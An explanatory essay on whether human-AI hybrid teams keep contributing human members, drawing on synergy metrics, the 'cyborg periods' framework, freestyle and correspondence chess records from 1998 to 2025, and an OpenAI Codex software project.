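# Do Human-AI Teams Last, or Do They Shed Their Human Members?

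## What a hybrid team is and what it would mean for one to last

A hybrid team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work together to produce a single result, such as a chess move or a working piece of software. These teams have sometimes done better than both people alone and AI alone, but it is less clear whether they will keep doing so as the AI improves. They may be a lasting way of dividing work, or a stage on the way to AI working by itself, in which case they will eventually shed their human members.

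Whether hybrid teams last matters for arguments about advanced AI as well as for jobs. Many of these arguments treat humans and AIs as two separate sides. A commenter in the online discussion *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?*, for instance, expects AIs to gang up on humans even if the AIs have different goals. That division doesn't describe a world of tightly knit hybrid teams well, because each AI would work alongside particular people and compete with other teams of humans and AIs. If the teams drop their human members, though, humans and AIs would again be on separate sides.

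### One team from chess and one from software

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled wondering what would happen if human and machine "played as partners". He tried this in 1998 with advanced chess, in which each player has an engine (a program that chooses chess moves without human help) at the board. The player thinks of possible moves, the engine calculates where they lead, and the player decides. According to Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, the engine was meant to calculate tactics and catch blunders, while the person supplied strategic judgement and longer plans. Chess players came to call such a pair a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, and for some years centaurs could beat the best engines.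 The word has since spread to any pairing in which a person directs an AI.

The software example, described in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), is quite different. A group at OpenAI set out to build a product without any person writing code. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. Over five months, three engineers, later seven, directed Codex as it made roughly 1,500 accepted changes and wrote about a million lines. The engineers decided what to work on next, turned users' feedback into conditions that a finished feature had to meet, and checked that the result worked. They could read the code before it was accepted, but they didn't have to. When Codex got stuck, they asked what tool or document it was missing and had Codex write that too.

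Centaur chess teams and the OpenAI engineers working with AI are both hybrid teams, though they divide the work differently. In a centaur team, the human partner chooses every move. The OpenAI engineers wrote no code, but the product depended on what they asked for and what they accepted.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, which compares the team with people working without AI. Lopopolo gives no matching estimate for Codex working without the engineers, which one would need to judge whether the engineers were worth having.

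### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gave the two comparisons separate names. Write P for performance on some agreed measure, for example the percentage of cases that someone gets right. Then, in the form that Ciancarini and Pareschi use,

$$\text{augmentation} = P(\text{team}) - P(\text{human})$$

$$\text{synergy} = P(\text{team}) - \max\{P(\text{human}),\, P(\text{AI})\}$$

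Augmentation is how much better a person does with AI than without it. Synergy is harder to get, because the team has to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

Suppose a person alone gets 60 of 100 cases right, the AI alone gets 80, and the two together get 75. Augmentation is 75 − 60 = 15, and synergy is 75 − 80 = −5. The AI helps the person a great deal, but someone who only wanted the most right answers should remove the person and let the AI work alone.

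This does happen. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several different tasks. On two of them the results went in opposite directions (all figures are percentages of right answers, or differences between them):

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
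| Invented example | 60 | 80 | 75 | +15 | −5 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

The AI raised people's scores more on the hotel reviews than on the birds, but only the hotel-review team would have done better without its human. So a large augmentation is not evidence that the person is contributing. The person may just have been weak at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. That would explain both results, but the experiment did not test it.

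Adding a person can make a team worse than its AI, even though the person is free to accept whatever the AI proposes, because people sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. In the invented example, the AI is right in 80 cases and the team in 75. The person might have corrected the AI in 5 cases and wrongly overruled it in 10. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) base their whole account of synergy on corrections, with synergy appearing only where one partner can recognise and repair the other's errors.

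Few experiments provide the data for this calculation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, but only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone. Without that score, the other results can show that AI helps people but not whether people improve on what the AI does alone.

Synergy is not always the right goal. Where law or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the sensible measure. They also note that a single accuracy score leaves out time and money, and treats trivial and disastrous errors alike. A person who lowers average accuracy a little but prevents the worst errors may be well worth keeping, and that team could show positive synergy on a measure that weighted errors by severity. The formulas don't apply to tasks that neither partner can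 do alone, because there is no solo performance to subtract from the team's.

### Three stages, and a separate timetable for each field

The scores above are snapshots of one AI at one time. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Cyborg Periods*, put the comparison in motion. They divide the history of a field into three stages:

- In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which is at most a little useful to them.
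- In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of both beat either one alone. This is the hybrid period of the field.
- In the AI period, AI outperforms people and does about as well alone as it does in a team. What people add is somewhere between negligible and harmful.

Synergy is positive during the hybrid period and falls to zero or below when it ends, but augmentation need not fall. For example, a person who would score 60 alone but copies an AI that scores 95 has an augmentation of 35 and a synergy of zero. People may therefore feel most helped by AI when they have stopped contributing.

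Kulveit and Hadshar's main point is that fields change over separately, and that each may do so twice, first entering a hybrid period and then leaving it. In 2023 they placed alignment research and high-level decisions in organisations in the human period, programming, trading and visual art in the hybrid period, and chess, Go and shogi in the AI period. That list is over three years old and was more a judgement than a measurement. They also allow that a field might pass through its hybrid period very quickly, skip it, or never leave it. They thought global supply chains had already been in one for decades. According to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a "centaur phase" in software that may be very brief.

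A hybrid team lasts, then, if the hybrid period of its field does not end. Hybrid teams in general could last in a weaker sense, if people kept moving to new fields as the hybrid period ended in older ones. What counts as a field is partly a matter of choice. Kulveit and Hadshar concede that a finer division might be more useful. The engineers in the OpenAI group, for example, were no longer needed to write code but were still choosing what it should do. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe the same thing as a moving boundary. When engines or agents overtake people at one kind of decision, human input there becomes mostly a source of error, but the same people may still be useful in setting goals, selecting tools or handling exceptions.

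A commenter under *Cyborg Periods* suggests identifying which period a field is in by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, all of it goes to people. In the hybrid period, it makes sense to split the money between people and AI, and it still would if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it goes to AI, and moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse.

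The budget test also addresses another commenter's objection that a chess player with an engine can never do worse than the engine alone, because the player can always play the move it suggests. That is true, but a player who does only that adds nothing, and the money spent on the player could have bought a faster computer. The fair comparison is between a team and an AI on the same total budget, so a team that costs more than an AI and only matches it counts as worse.

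### Staying, staying in name only, and leaving

When a hybrid period ends, three outcomes are possible for the people involved. People who argue about the future of work often confuse these outcomes.

The people on a hybrid team can stay as contributing members, stay as nominal members, or leave. Members are contributing if removing them would make the team's results worse, or make results of the same quality more expensive. Nominal members no longer improve what the team produces, but keep their place because of a rule, custom, or their ownership of the business. "Shedding" covers both outcomes in which people stop contributing, whether they leave or stay as nominal members.

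Suppose an AI at a hospital drafts reports on scans and a radiologist signs them. If the radiologist changes one report in fifty and the changes are mostly right, the radiologist is a contributing member of the team. If the radiologist signs everything unread, or makes changes that do as much harm as good, the membership is nominal. If the reports go out without a signature, the radiologist has left the team. A promise that there will "always be a human in the loop" rules out only the last case. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a human in the loop "ceremonially". It lists ways people fail to add value that could also describe the nominal radiologist: accepting a wrong answer because the system seems authoritative, interfering where the system already does better, and growing less watchful after a long run of correct outputs.

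The contributing radiologist and the nominal one look alike from outside because they draw the same salary and sign the same reports. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to let the AI finish a random share of the cases alone, spend the money saved on better or more computing for those cases, and then compare the errors. The radiologist was contributing if the AI-only reports are worse, and not otherwise. An easier check is to review the cases where the radiologist overruled the AI and count how many errors this corrected and how many it introduced, though this misses anything a person does earlier in the process, such as deciding which patients to scan.

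Headcount is a poor guide to whether the humans in a hybrid team are contributing. Lopopolo's group at first spent every Friday cleaning up bad code that Codex had produced. Then the engineers wrote their standards into the project and set Codex to do the cleaning on a schedule. In the same months, the group grew from three engineers to seven. Neither the handover of work nor the growth shows whether the seven were contributing. Running a version of the project in which Codex received the users' feedback directly and set its own priorities would come much closer to showing that.

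The removal test can miss the contribution of someone who catches rare but catastrophic errors. Suppose a person's only contribution is to catch one such error in every 10,000 cases. A trial of 1,000 cases has about a nine in ten chance of containing none of these errors, so the person would usually be classified as nominal. Only a much longer trial, or one with rare failures deliberately added, could reveal the contribution.

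The commenter with the $1,000 budget also leaves open whether people who only tell an AI what they want count as members of the team. Even an AI that does everything better than people needs to find out what they want, so the people who tell it are in some sense valuable to the work. If that made them contributing members, no team serving human wishes could ever shed its humans, and the question would have the same answer in every field. It seems better to treat them as clients, just as someone who tells an architect how many bedrooms a house should have is indispensable to the project but not a member of the firm.

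## Freestyle chess tournaments, 1998 to 2017

Chess has a long public record of hybrid teams in competition. In the earliest events, both sides had an engine and a strong player, so the results couldn't show whether the player added anything to the engine. Later tournaments also let engines play alone against teams, so their results come much closer to measuring synergy.

### From León to open tournaments

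Kasparov played the first advanced chess match at León, in Spain, in June 1998, against Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster (the highest title in chess). Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. In two of the six games they could also consult a database of past games. The match ended 3–3. León held more of these events through 2002. Viswanathan Anand of India won in 1999, 2000 and 2001, then lost the title to Vladimir Kramnik.

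Every competitor at León was a person paired with an engine. Anand's run is weak evidence that a strong player could still outperform the others when everyone had the same software, but it doesn't show whether Anand with Fritz was better than Fritz alone.

Between 2005 and 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle chess tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, which the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran on an internet chess server. People entered from home under nicknames and could use any help they liked, including several engines, databases, friends and hired grandmasters, or let an engine play every move. In most of the tournaments, each side had about an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move.

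The most feared entrant in June 2005 was Hydra, a chess machine with purpose-built hardware that the PAL Group itself was developing. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives the scores. A 16-processor Hydra playing alone scored 3.5 points from 8 games. A 32-processor Hydra, in whose games people could intervene, scored 4, though its operators had installed that version two days earlier and hadn't fully tested it. Neither reached the quarter-finals. An entry called ZackS scored 6.5, one point more than anyone else.

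### What the winning amateurs did

ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a strong colleague and computers. Some spectators suspected that ZackS was Kasparov. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the nickname belonged to Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who were rated 1685 and 1398 and used three ordinary computers.

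Chess ratings follow the Elo system, which turns the gap *d* between two players into the share of points that the stronger one should expect:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 76%, counting a draw as half a win. Some of the amateurs' opponents were rated roughly 1,000 points above them, which raises the expected score to 99.7%, so without computers the amateurs would have lost almost every game against those opponents.

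Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked a few candidate moves in each position, usually three or fewer, based on experience or agreement among the engines. The partners then explored different lines. This directed the computers' search and helped with the horizon effect, in which an engine that looks a certain number of moves ahead misses whatever comes just after.

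When one of the amateurs found something promising, they compared different engines' evaluations of it, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine tended to evaluate particular kinds of position, and they sometimes overruled all the engines. In the third game of the final, almost every engine's first choice at move 23 was a quiet pawn move. The amateurs moved their queen instead, so that Dobrov would have to put the black queen on a worse square before advancing the central pawns. They won the game, which decided the match.

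Much of the work in that game came before it started. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server, hundreds of them in the opening they chose. They had also found an aggressive pawn move, for move 16, in a correspondence game from several months earlier. Opening books rated the position as fine for Black because White had usually retreated a bishop there. By the time they played the pawn move, Dobrov had used about six minutes, while they had gained two from the seconds added for each move. They later used the time they had saved to analyze the position.

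They had trouble in very complicated positions, which they couldn't understand in an hour. They nearly lost a game in an earlier match for this reason.

### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov drew a general rule from the amateurs' victory. In his 2010 essay, quoted in Teeming Multitudes (2010), he wrote that a "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly to him, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, finds the same claim in Kasparov's 2017 book. The claim became a popular argument that people would keep a place beside strong AI if they learned to work with it well.

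ZackS, though, won only one of the eight tournaments:

| Final | Winner | Behind the nickname |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | ZackS | Two amateurs with three ordinary computers |
| April 2006 | Zor_champ | The Hydra machine |
| July 2006 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka, with a grandmaster and another titled player |
| October 2006 | Xakru | Two Czech players with international titles in correspondence chess |
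| March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician and club player |
| June 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich with Iweta Rajlich, a titled player |
| 2007, seventh event | Ibermax | Anson Williams, an experienced English centaur player |
| 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio of Italy |

Hydra's win is hard to reconcile with the first half of the rule. Ten months after failing to reach the quarter-finals, Hydra took first place by a full point, using all 64 of its processing nodes. It may have had help, since Chess Programming Wiki says Hydra played freestyle along with its sponsor, who used the nickname Zorchamp, but computing power was obviously a large part of that entry. The two Rajlich wins don't fit well with the second half, because those teams had strong players and the author of an engine that many of their rivals were using.

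A strong team can also have a good process. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, both played in these events and reported on them. In *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, Nickel (2006) called the Rajlich team's preparation the most professional and credited the decisive moments of the final more to people's positional ideas than to hardware. But if we assume that every winner had the better process, no result could contradict the rule.

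ZackS's later results offer a fairer test. The team shared third place under another name in October 2006 and came 54th out of 112 in the preliminaries of June 2007. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) includes a freestyle rating list that places ZackS 33rd, at 2616 after 65 games, against 2740 for Rajlich. The Elo formula gives Rajlich an expected score of about 67% against ZackS. The amateurs were good freestyle players and their 2005 win wasn't a fluke, but they were some way short of the best.

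The narrower point that a freestyle player didn't need to be strong at chess is well supported. About 20 titled players entered in June 2007, and none of the grandmasters qualified for the final. Nielsen, whose rating of 2163 is that of a good club player, reached the March 2007 final with a computer that was below average for the field. Calling such players "weak humans" is a bit misleading, though. Stephen was weak at chess but, after 10,000 engine games, very experienced at running chess engines.

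### How engines did without anyone at the board

An engine-only entry still included human work, because its owner chose the hardware and software and often built the opening book (the stored moves an engine plays before it starts calculating). One entry's book often covered the first 25 moves. So comparing centaurs with engine-only entries measures only what people added during the game.

In 2005, people seemed to add a lot to the engines they played with. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reported that a grandmaster with a weaker machine had "completely outclassed" the last engine-only entry. In April 2006, when the time control was 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, four of the eight finalists were pure engines. The organisers then went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move to give people more time for analysis.

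In *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (Nickel, 2006), Nielsen argued that pure engines could reach an average level but that the top needed "a little extra". The evidence was that engines made up 30% to 50% of the field in the autumn preliminaries but took only two of the ten places in the final. This is weak evidence, because if engines had been as good as centaurs, they would still have taken two places or fewer by chance between 5% and 38% of the time, depending on their actual share of the field. The two entries that ran on automatic in the final both shared third place, and one of them would have tied for first if it had won its last game, which it lost.

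By June 2007, teams with a human no longer did better than engines alone, at least in the preliminaries. Mission Control, the Rybka engine running alone on 32 processors, finished first out of 112 entries. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the entrants let their engines play automatically and that five of the ten qualifiers were engine-only. Engine-only entries therefore qualified at about the same rate as the others, as one would expect if the person at the board made no difference.

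People appeared to do better in the final. Mission Control came sixth, behind a top four that Nickel described as centaurs. In the first round, its opponents steered it into a sharp, fashionable opening and then played a fairly new move that was not in its opening book. The engine kept playing quickly when it needed more time to calculate. Three moves later, after a short analysis, the centaur team found a bishop move whose point was a sacrifice six moves further on. The engine detected the sacrifice too late and resigned. This is a clear case of people correcting for an engine's faults, by preparing the trap, looking beyond the engine's search horizon and using the clock better.

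It was one game, however, and the final standings can't carry much weight. The ten finalists played nine games each, and 62% of the games were draws. Suppose all ten had been equally good. Chance alone would then have spread their scores around the average of 4.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{9 \times 0.38 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.92$$

The real scores had a standard deviation of 1.05, so ten equally strong entries would have produced a fairly similar table. The labels are also unreliable. One of the "centaurs" that tied for second played only two of its nine games as a centaur and let the engine play the other seven alone.

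Unequal hardware further complicates the comparison. At least one of the leading centaur teams used a four-processor machine, while Mission Control had 32 processors. If a person with a small computer does as well as a big computer alone, the person may be contributing something that equal scores don't reflect. None of the PAL/CSS events gave centaurs and engines the same hardware and software, which a proper test would have needed.

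### Regan's study of the moves

When there are few games to compare, researchers can grade the moves instead. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, did this in 2013 in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. His data covered all the PAL/CSS tournaments, the León events, world computer championships, correspondence championships and a long series of engine matches known as CEGT. Each of the 4,374 data points was one entrant's performance over at least 100 moves.

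Regan had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse every position and computed three measures:

- Agreement is the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's own choice.
- Raw error is the average amount, in Stockfish's evaluation, by which the moves played fell short of the best ones.
- Scaled error is the same average, adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player was, because people make larger errors in lopsided positions.

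Regan's main comparison covered 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone from the same years. If the two groups had been equal, freestyle teams would have taken about half of the top places. They took 8 of the top 10 for agreement, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100, but slightly less than half of the top places on both error measures. When Regan added engines from the next five years, the freestyle teams still led on agreement and were about even on error.

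These two results are hard to reconcile if agreement with Stockfish indicates quality. Many positions contain two moves of nearly equal value, and playing Stockfish's first choice raises agreement without reducing error. A team that consulted several engines and played the move most of them ranked highest would probably agree with another engine too, which would produce Regan's pattern with no improvement in play. Regan didn't test this explanation, but the error measures reflect quality of play more directly than agreement does, and they show no advantage for the teams.

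These results don't show that people were useless either. Regan traces the engines' good error scores to the CEGT matches, where each engine had 120 minutes for its first 40 moves, much longer than the freestyle players had. Stockfish, which judged the moves, rarely spent more than 20 seconds on one, less than the players did. Regan argues that such a judge can still compare overall quality, much as a coarse net can compare how densely particles fill two bodies of water. That seems right for averages. But if a person found a deep idea that Stockfish missed in its 20 seconds, the study would count it as a mistake, and people were most likely to be adding something on those moves.

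Choosing Stockfish 4 to judge the moves did remove one bias. Regan's earlier version of the study had used Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves matched its choices partly because they had used a similar engine.

### Cowen's four sources of human value

The economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over* used freestyle chess as a model for future work. In a November 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *What are humans still good for?*, Cowen wondered whether that model would soon stop applying, and listed four ways a person could still improve on an engine.

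The first was pruning. An engine spends some of its time on pointless lines, and a person can occasionally see which ones to cut. As engines improve, people have less to prune.

A person could also run several engines and have them analyze further the lines where they disagreed. Cowen thought this source might last the longest, since better engines don't necessarily stop disagreeing. But people would have to look deeper to find a disagreement that mattered, and then decide which engine to trust. Choosing between engines was easier when they had familiar weaknesses, such as Deep Blue's trouble with blocked pawns, and it gets harder as they all approach perfect play.

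Time management was the third source of gains. A person can tell the engine to recapture a piece at once, or to keep thinking when the position is critical. Mission Control's quick moves in its lost game are an example of the poor use of time that could be corrected. Cowen expected such gains to become harder to find as programs improved.

Finally, someone who knew the opposing engine's opening book could prepare a trap. Cowen noted that an engine can partly protect itself by varying its openings at random.

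All of these take time, and a person in a hurry also makes mistakes. In Cowen's view, the best teams were better than engines alone in 90-minute games around 2008. He reported that by 2013 some commentators on a computer-chess forum thought people no longer added anything in games of that length, but still did at a day per move. Cowen said the 2013 claim needed more systematic testing.

By this argument, a person's contribution could shrink for years and then vanish quite suddenly. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to find an improvement on the engine's move one year, thirty minutes a few years later, and then two hours. In a 90-minute game, that person goes from useful to slightly useful to no use at all. Cowen imagined the same happening to someone who helps a computer read medical scans, adding value for thirteen years and then none.

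### The events of 2014 and 2017

Organisers didn't repeat the PAL/CSS format regularly after 2008, so there is no regular series of events to test Cowen's forecast against. Ozymandias (2019), a freestyle player, complained that the later events differed from one another and lacked continuity. Infinity Chess, a server that Nickel helped to promote, held two of the largest of these later events.

The Freestyle Battle 2014 was a two-month contest in which 30 invited players each played all the others, at 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams's team won, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala of the Philippines. Williams had three partners, including a specialist in opening books. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes him working alone with rented servers and three of the best engines.

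A team with several people still won in April 2014, about five months after Cowen's post. The standings may have depended more on avoiding disasters than on finding better moves. Molina, who played in the event, estimated in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) that 95% of the chess was of very high quality and that the remaining 5% had a large influence on the results. Some entrants missed games. To reach the top, a player had to beat the weakest entrants repeatedly.

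The Ultimate Challenge of spring 2017 had a prize fund of $20,000. An engine called Zor finished first, and the best centaur, playing as Thomas A. Anderson, was third. People sometimes take this as the moment when engines overtook centaurs. But the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* put the field at about 60 shortly before the start, of whom only about a third were freestyle players. If everyone had been equally good, an engine would have come first two times in three. The best of 20 centaurs among 60 entrants would have finished, on average, in place

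$$\frac{60 + 1}{20 + 1} \approx 2.9$$

Third place is therefore the expected result if having a person at the board made no difference. That still counts against centaurs, because a hybrid period is over once teams only match the engines.

Participants' accounts support this. In the thread *$20,000 ICUC*, one poster wrote that engines could now draw a game on their own and that no human could suggest anything their analysis had missed. Another attributed most of the wins to errors in opening books or to a small group of weak entrants, some of whom played as centaurs. Draws were already common in 2006, at 54% in the April final and 75% in July, when the games were longer. If an engine can reliably draw against anyone, a human partner can do very little to improve its score.

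Kasparov disagreed. In a conversation with Cowen published in May 2017, while the Ultimate Challenge was under way, he said he was confident that a centaur team with the right operator could still beat the best computers. The tournament doesn't refute this, because such an operator might exist but not have entered. But the prize was $20,000, and none of the experienced centaurs that entered finished first.

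### Which skills still counted

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) used centaur chess to study how AI changes competition between organisations. They found that engines replaced traditional chess skill and created a role for new abilities that complemented the engine. The tournament reports fit this well, since grandmasters failed to qualify while people with modest ratings and long experience of engines reached finals.

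Some people were evidently better centaurs than others, which shows that people affected the results but not that they improved on the engine. If one centaur leaves the engine's moves alone and another keeps replacing them with worse ones, the first will finish higher, and skill at working with engines will predict the standings even though neither person improves on the engine. Only a comparison with the engine alone, on the same hardware, could show whether the better centaur was contributing.

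The length of the hybrid period is also uncertain. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which the writer Gwern put it at barely a decade. He thought it would have been even shorter if computer-chess research had continued at full strength after Deep Blue or if the centaur tournaments had kept running. His estimate seems about right for games of an hour or two, in which teams had a visible advantage in 2005, a doubtful one by 2007 and no detectable one in 2017. Another commenter objected that chess, with its limited moves and complete information, is a poor guide to other human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess when it favoured people.

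## Correspondence chess, Go and other games

Cowen expected people to stop being useful in fast games first and in slow games last, because it takes time to find an improvement on an engine's move. Correspondence chess gives people far more time than any freestyle tournament did. Players send their moves through a server, and in championship games each has 50 days for every ten moves. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. If people can still improve on an engine anywhere in chess, they should be able to here, so these games are the hardest test of the claim that people add nothing.

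### The world championship finals

In a final, every player plays one game against each of the others. The champion's wins minus losses, written as +2 or +3, give a rough idea of how far the best player could get ahead of the field:

| Final | Years | Champion | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | +12 |
| 18th | 2003–2005 | Joop van Oosterom | +8 |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | Marjan Šemrl | +6 |
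| 29th | 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | +3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | +2 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten joint champions | 0, leaving out one opponent who died |

The figures for Berliner and Edwards come from Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The next three come from the ICCF's tables, *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

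Berliner won without an engine, so his +12 reflects a difference in human skill. Edwards writes that even in 1996, publicly available engines were too weak to influence play much. He recently checked his own older games with modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. As engines improved, players stopped making those errors, which left their opponents fewer chances to win.

Edwards's +2 is weaker evidence of good play than it looks, because one of the wins came from a clerical error. Some other results in that final are also poor evidence of how well people played. Apart from Steffen Bock, who came last, nobody won or lost more than two games. A poster in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of Bock's losses through the engine Stockfish and found the final positions even.

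A poster in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, misreported the 33rd final as having 126 draws and no decisive games. If every game had been drawn, all 17 finalists would have tied. The count is also too small, since 17 players play 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 games.

According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), the other ten games were wins because Dronov, the former champion, died suddenly during the event and ten opponents each received a win. Those ten drew all their other games, finished with 8.5 points out of 16 and shared the title. The six who had drawn with Dronov finished on 8. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023), posters counted 55 draws in late November 2023 and nine wins a month later, after Dronov's death on 7 December. On the ICCF site, one of the ten games ends with a check that Dronov could have escaped simply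 by moving his king.

So no finalist beat a living opponent. The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players, because the federation couldn't find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. By late August 2026, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54% of its games (about 57 of 105) had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" The unfinished games may be a little more likely to produce a win, since players often agree to a draw early when neither side is making progress.

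### Edwards against Osipov

Edwards got some of his earlier wins by playing moves that the engines of the time ranked lower. Before a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, he studied a position for which a specialist book gave only one move, castling. Engines favoured it too, because it kept White a pawn ahead. Edwards realised that castling led to a drawn ending, since Black could block the dark squares. He moved a rook instead, aiming for a different ending that was winning, though the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. It took him another 56 moves. If his account is right, this was synergy, because an engine left alone would have castled and drawn.

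He tried something more ambitious in the 32nd final, against Sergey Osipov of Russia. He picked an opening that Osipov had previously handled inaccurately, and that locks the pawns so that the pieces can manoeuvre behind them for a long time. By move 27 Black's king was already moving away from the side where White hoped to attack.

Edwards's plan was to lure Black's pawns forward on the other side. It had four steps:

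1. Threaten to open lines with White's b-pawn, so that Black would push the a-pawn from a5 to a4.
2. Manoeuvre until Black had to advance the b-pawn from b6 to b5.
3. Force the same pawn on to b4.
4. Force it to b3, then double the rooks on the g-file and overwhelm Black's position.

The first step took two moves. The second took until move 71, when Black's b-pawn advanced after 37 moves without a capture or pawn move by either player. An engine searching ahead from move 30 could not connect White's shuffling to a pawn move 40 moves later.

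Edwards believed he could force the third step as well, but that it would take more than 50 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He tried a different route, and the game was drawn at move 119.

The game is good evidence that a person can reason about a locked position in a way that engines of 2020 didn't. It is much weaker evidence that the person improved the team's results, because the game was drawn, and an engine playing White alone would probably have drawn too. In Edwards's own judgement, the plan would have worked without the 50-move limit. He considers long manoeuvring of this kind the main hope left to people now that engines evaluate positions with neural networks.

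### What the draws hide

The Lichess poster who counted the draws concluded that people are "no longer competitive factors". The few decisive games at lower levels seem to support this. The 2024 Candidates' Tournament, the stage below the final, had produced 136 draws and one win when the poster wrote, and the loser of that one game had played a move outside the engine's first five choices. Another poster offered a qualifying game as proof that engines still had room to improve. In that game, Black captured a knight with the wrong piece, which even a weak engine immediately rates as a mistake worth about six pawns. The player had apparently overruled the engine or copied its move wrongly, and lost a game that the engine would have held.

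These losses are a biased sample, though, because game results reflect people's mistakes but not most of their improvements. A person who makes a position worse can turn a draw into a loss, but if they make it slightly better, the opponent's engine usually still finds a way to draw.

Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth among American correspondence players, argued that human skill mattered in an interview with Nastasio (2018), *Talking modern correspondence chess*. Morrow sorted possible moves by type (all the pawn moves, then all the knight moves), made the engine examine moves it had passed over, and sometimes rejected its first choice. He said that players who merely copied the engine could reach a decent rating but not the top. He was still using a computer from 2008, so he probably did not owe his ranking to superior hardware, though he may have owed it more to diligence than to insight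 into chess. A reader, jjmolina, commented under the interview that chess ability hardly mattered in centaur play.

Morrow also expected it all to end fairly soon, because players would learn to avoid losing by choosing safe openings. He was less accurate about engines, doubting that neural-network programs that taught themselves would catch up with the knowledge stored in correspondence games. Five years later Edwards blamed engines with neural networks for the disappearance of wins.

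Top chess engines differ in strength, but games from the normal starting position no longer reveal it because so many are drawn. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a human panel therefore picks 50 openings that give one side a large advantage, and the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. If one engine wins with the better side and draws with the worse one, it has outplayed the other. A poster in the Lichess thread explained that the panel must choose positions where a win and a draw are about equally likely. With a slightly smaller advantage almost every game is drawn, and from balanced openings the ranking of the top engines is nearly random.

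The effect of computing power may have become just as hard to see in the results. A poster in Uski's thread said that one finalist, Tansel Turgut, had a machine that could run 256 processes at once. Turgut drew with everyone except Dronov, as did the other nine champions.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. People may still understand some positions better than engines do, and the draws don't disprove that. But a person whose understanding never changes a result isn't contributing to the team. By that standard, the hybrid period in top correspondence chess seems to have ended, probably by about 2022. Some doubt remains because no finalist was an engine playing alone, so nobody knows whether one would also have drawn all those games.

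### A test that would settle it

The direct test would be to pit an expert with an engine against a novice who always plays the first choice of the same engine on the same hardware. Nobody seems to have done this. A poster in the Lichess thread proposed half of it, which was to enter a federation event, let Stockfish think for three minutes a move, and see whether every game is drawn. The poster didn't know anyone willing to do it. Even a perfect run of draws would show only that the engine can avoid losing, not whether an expert could have won some of those games.

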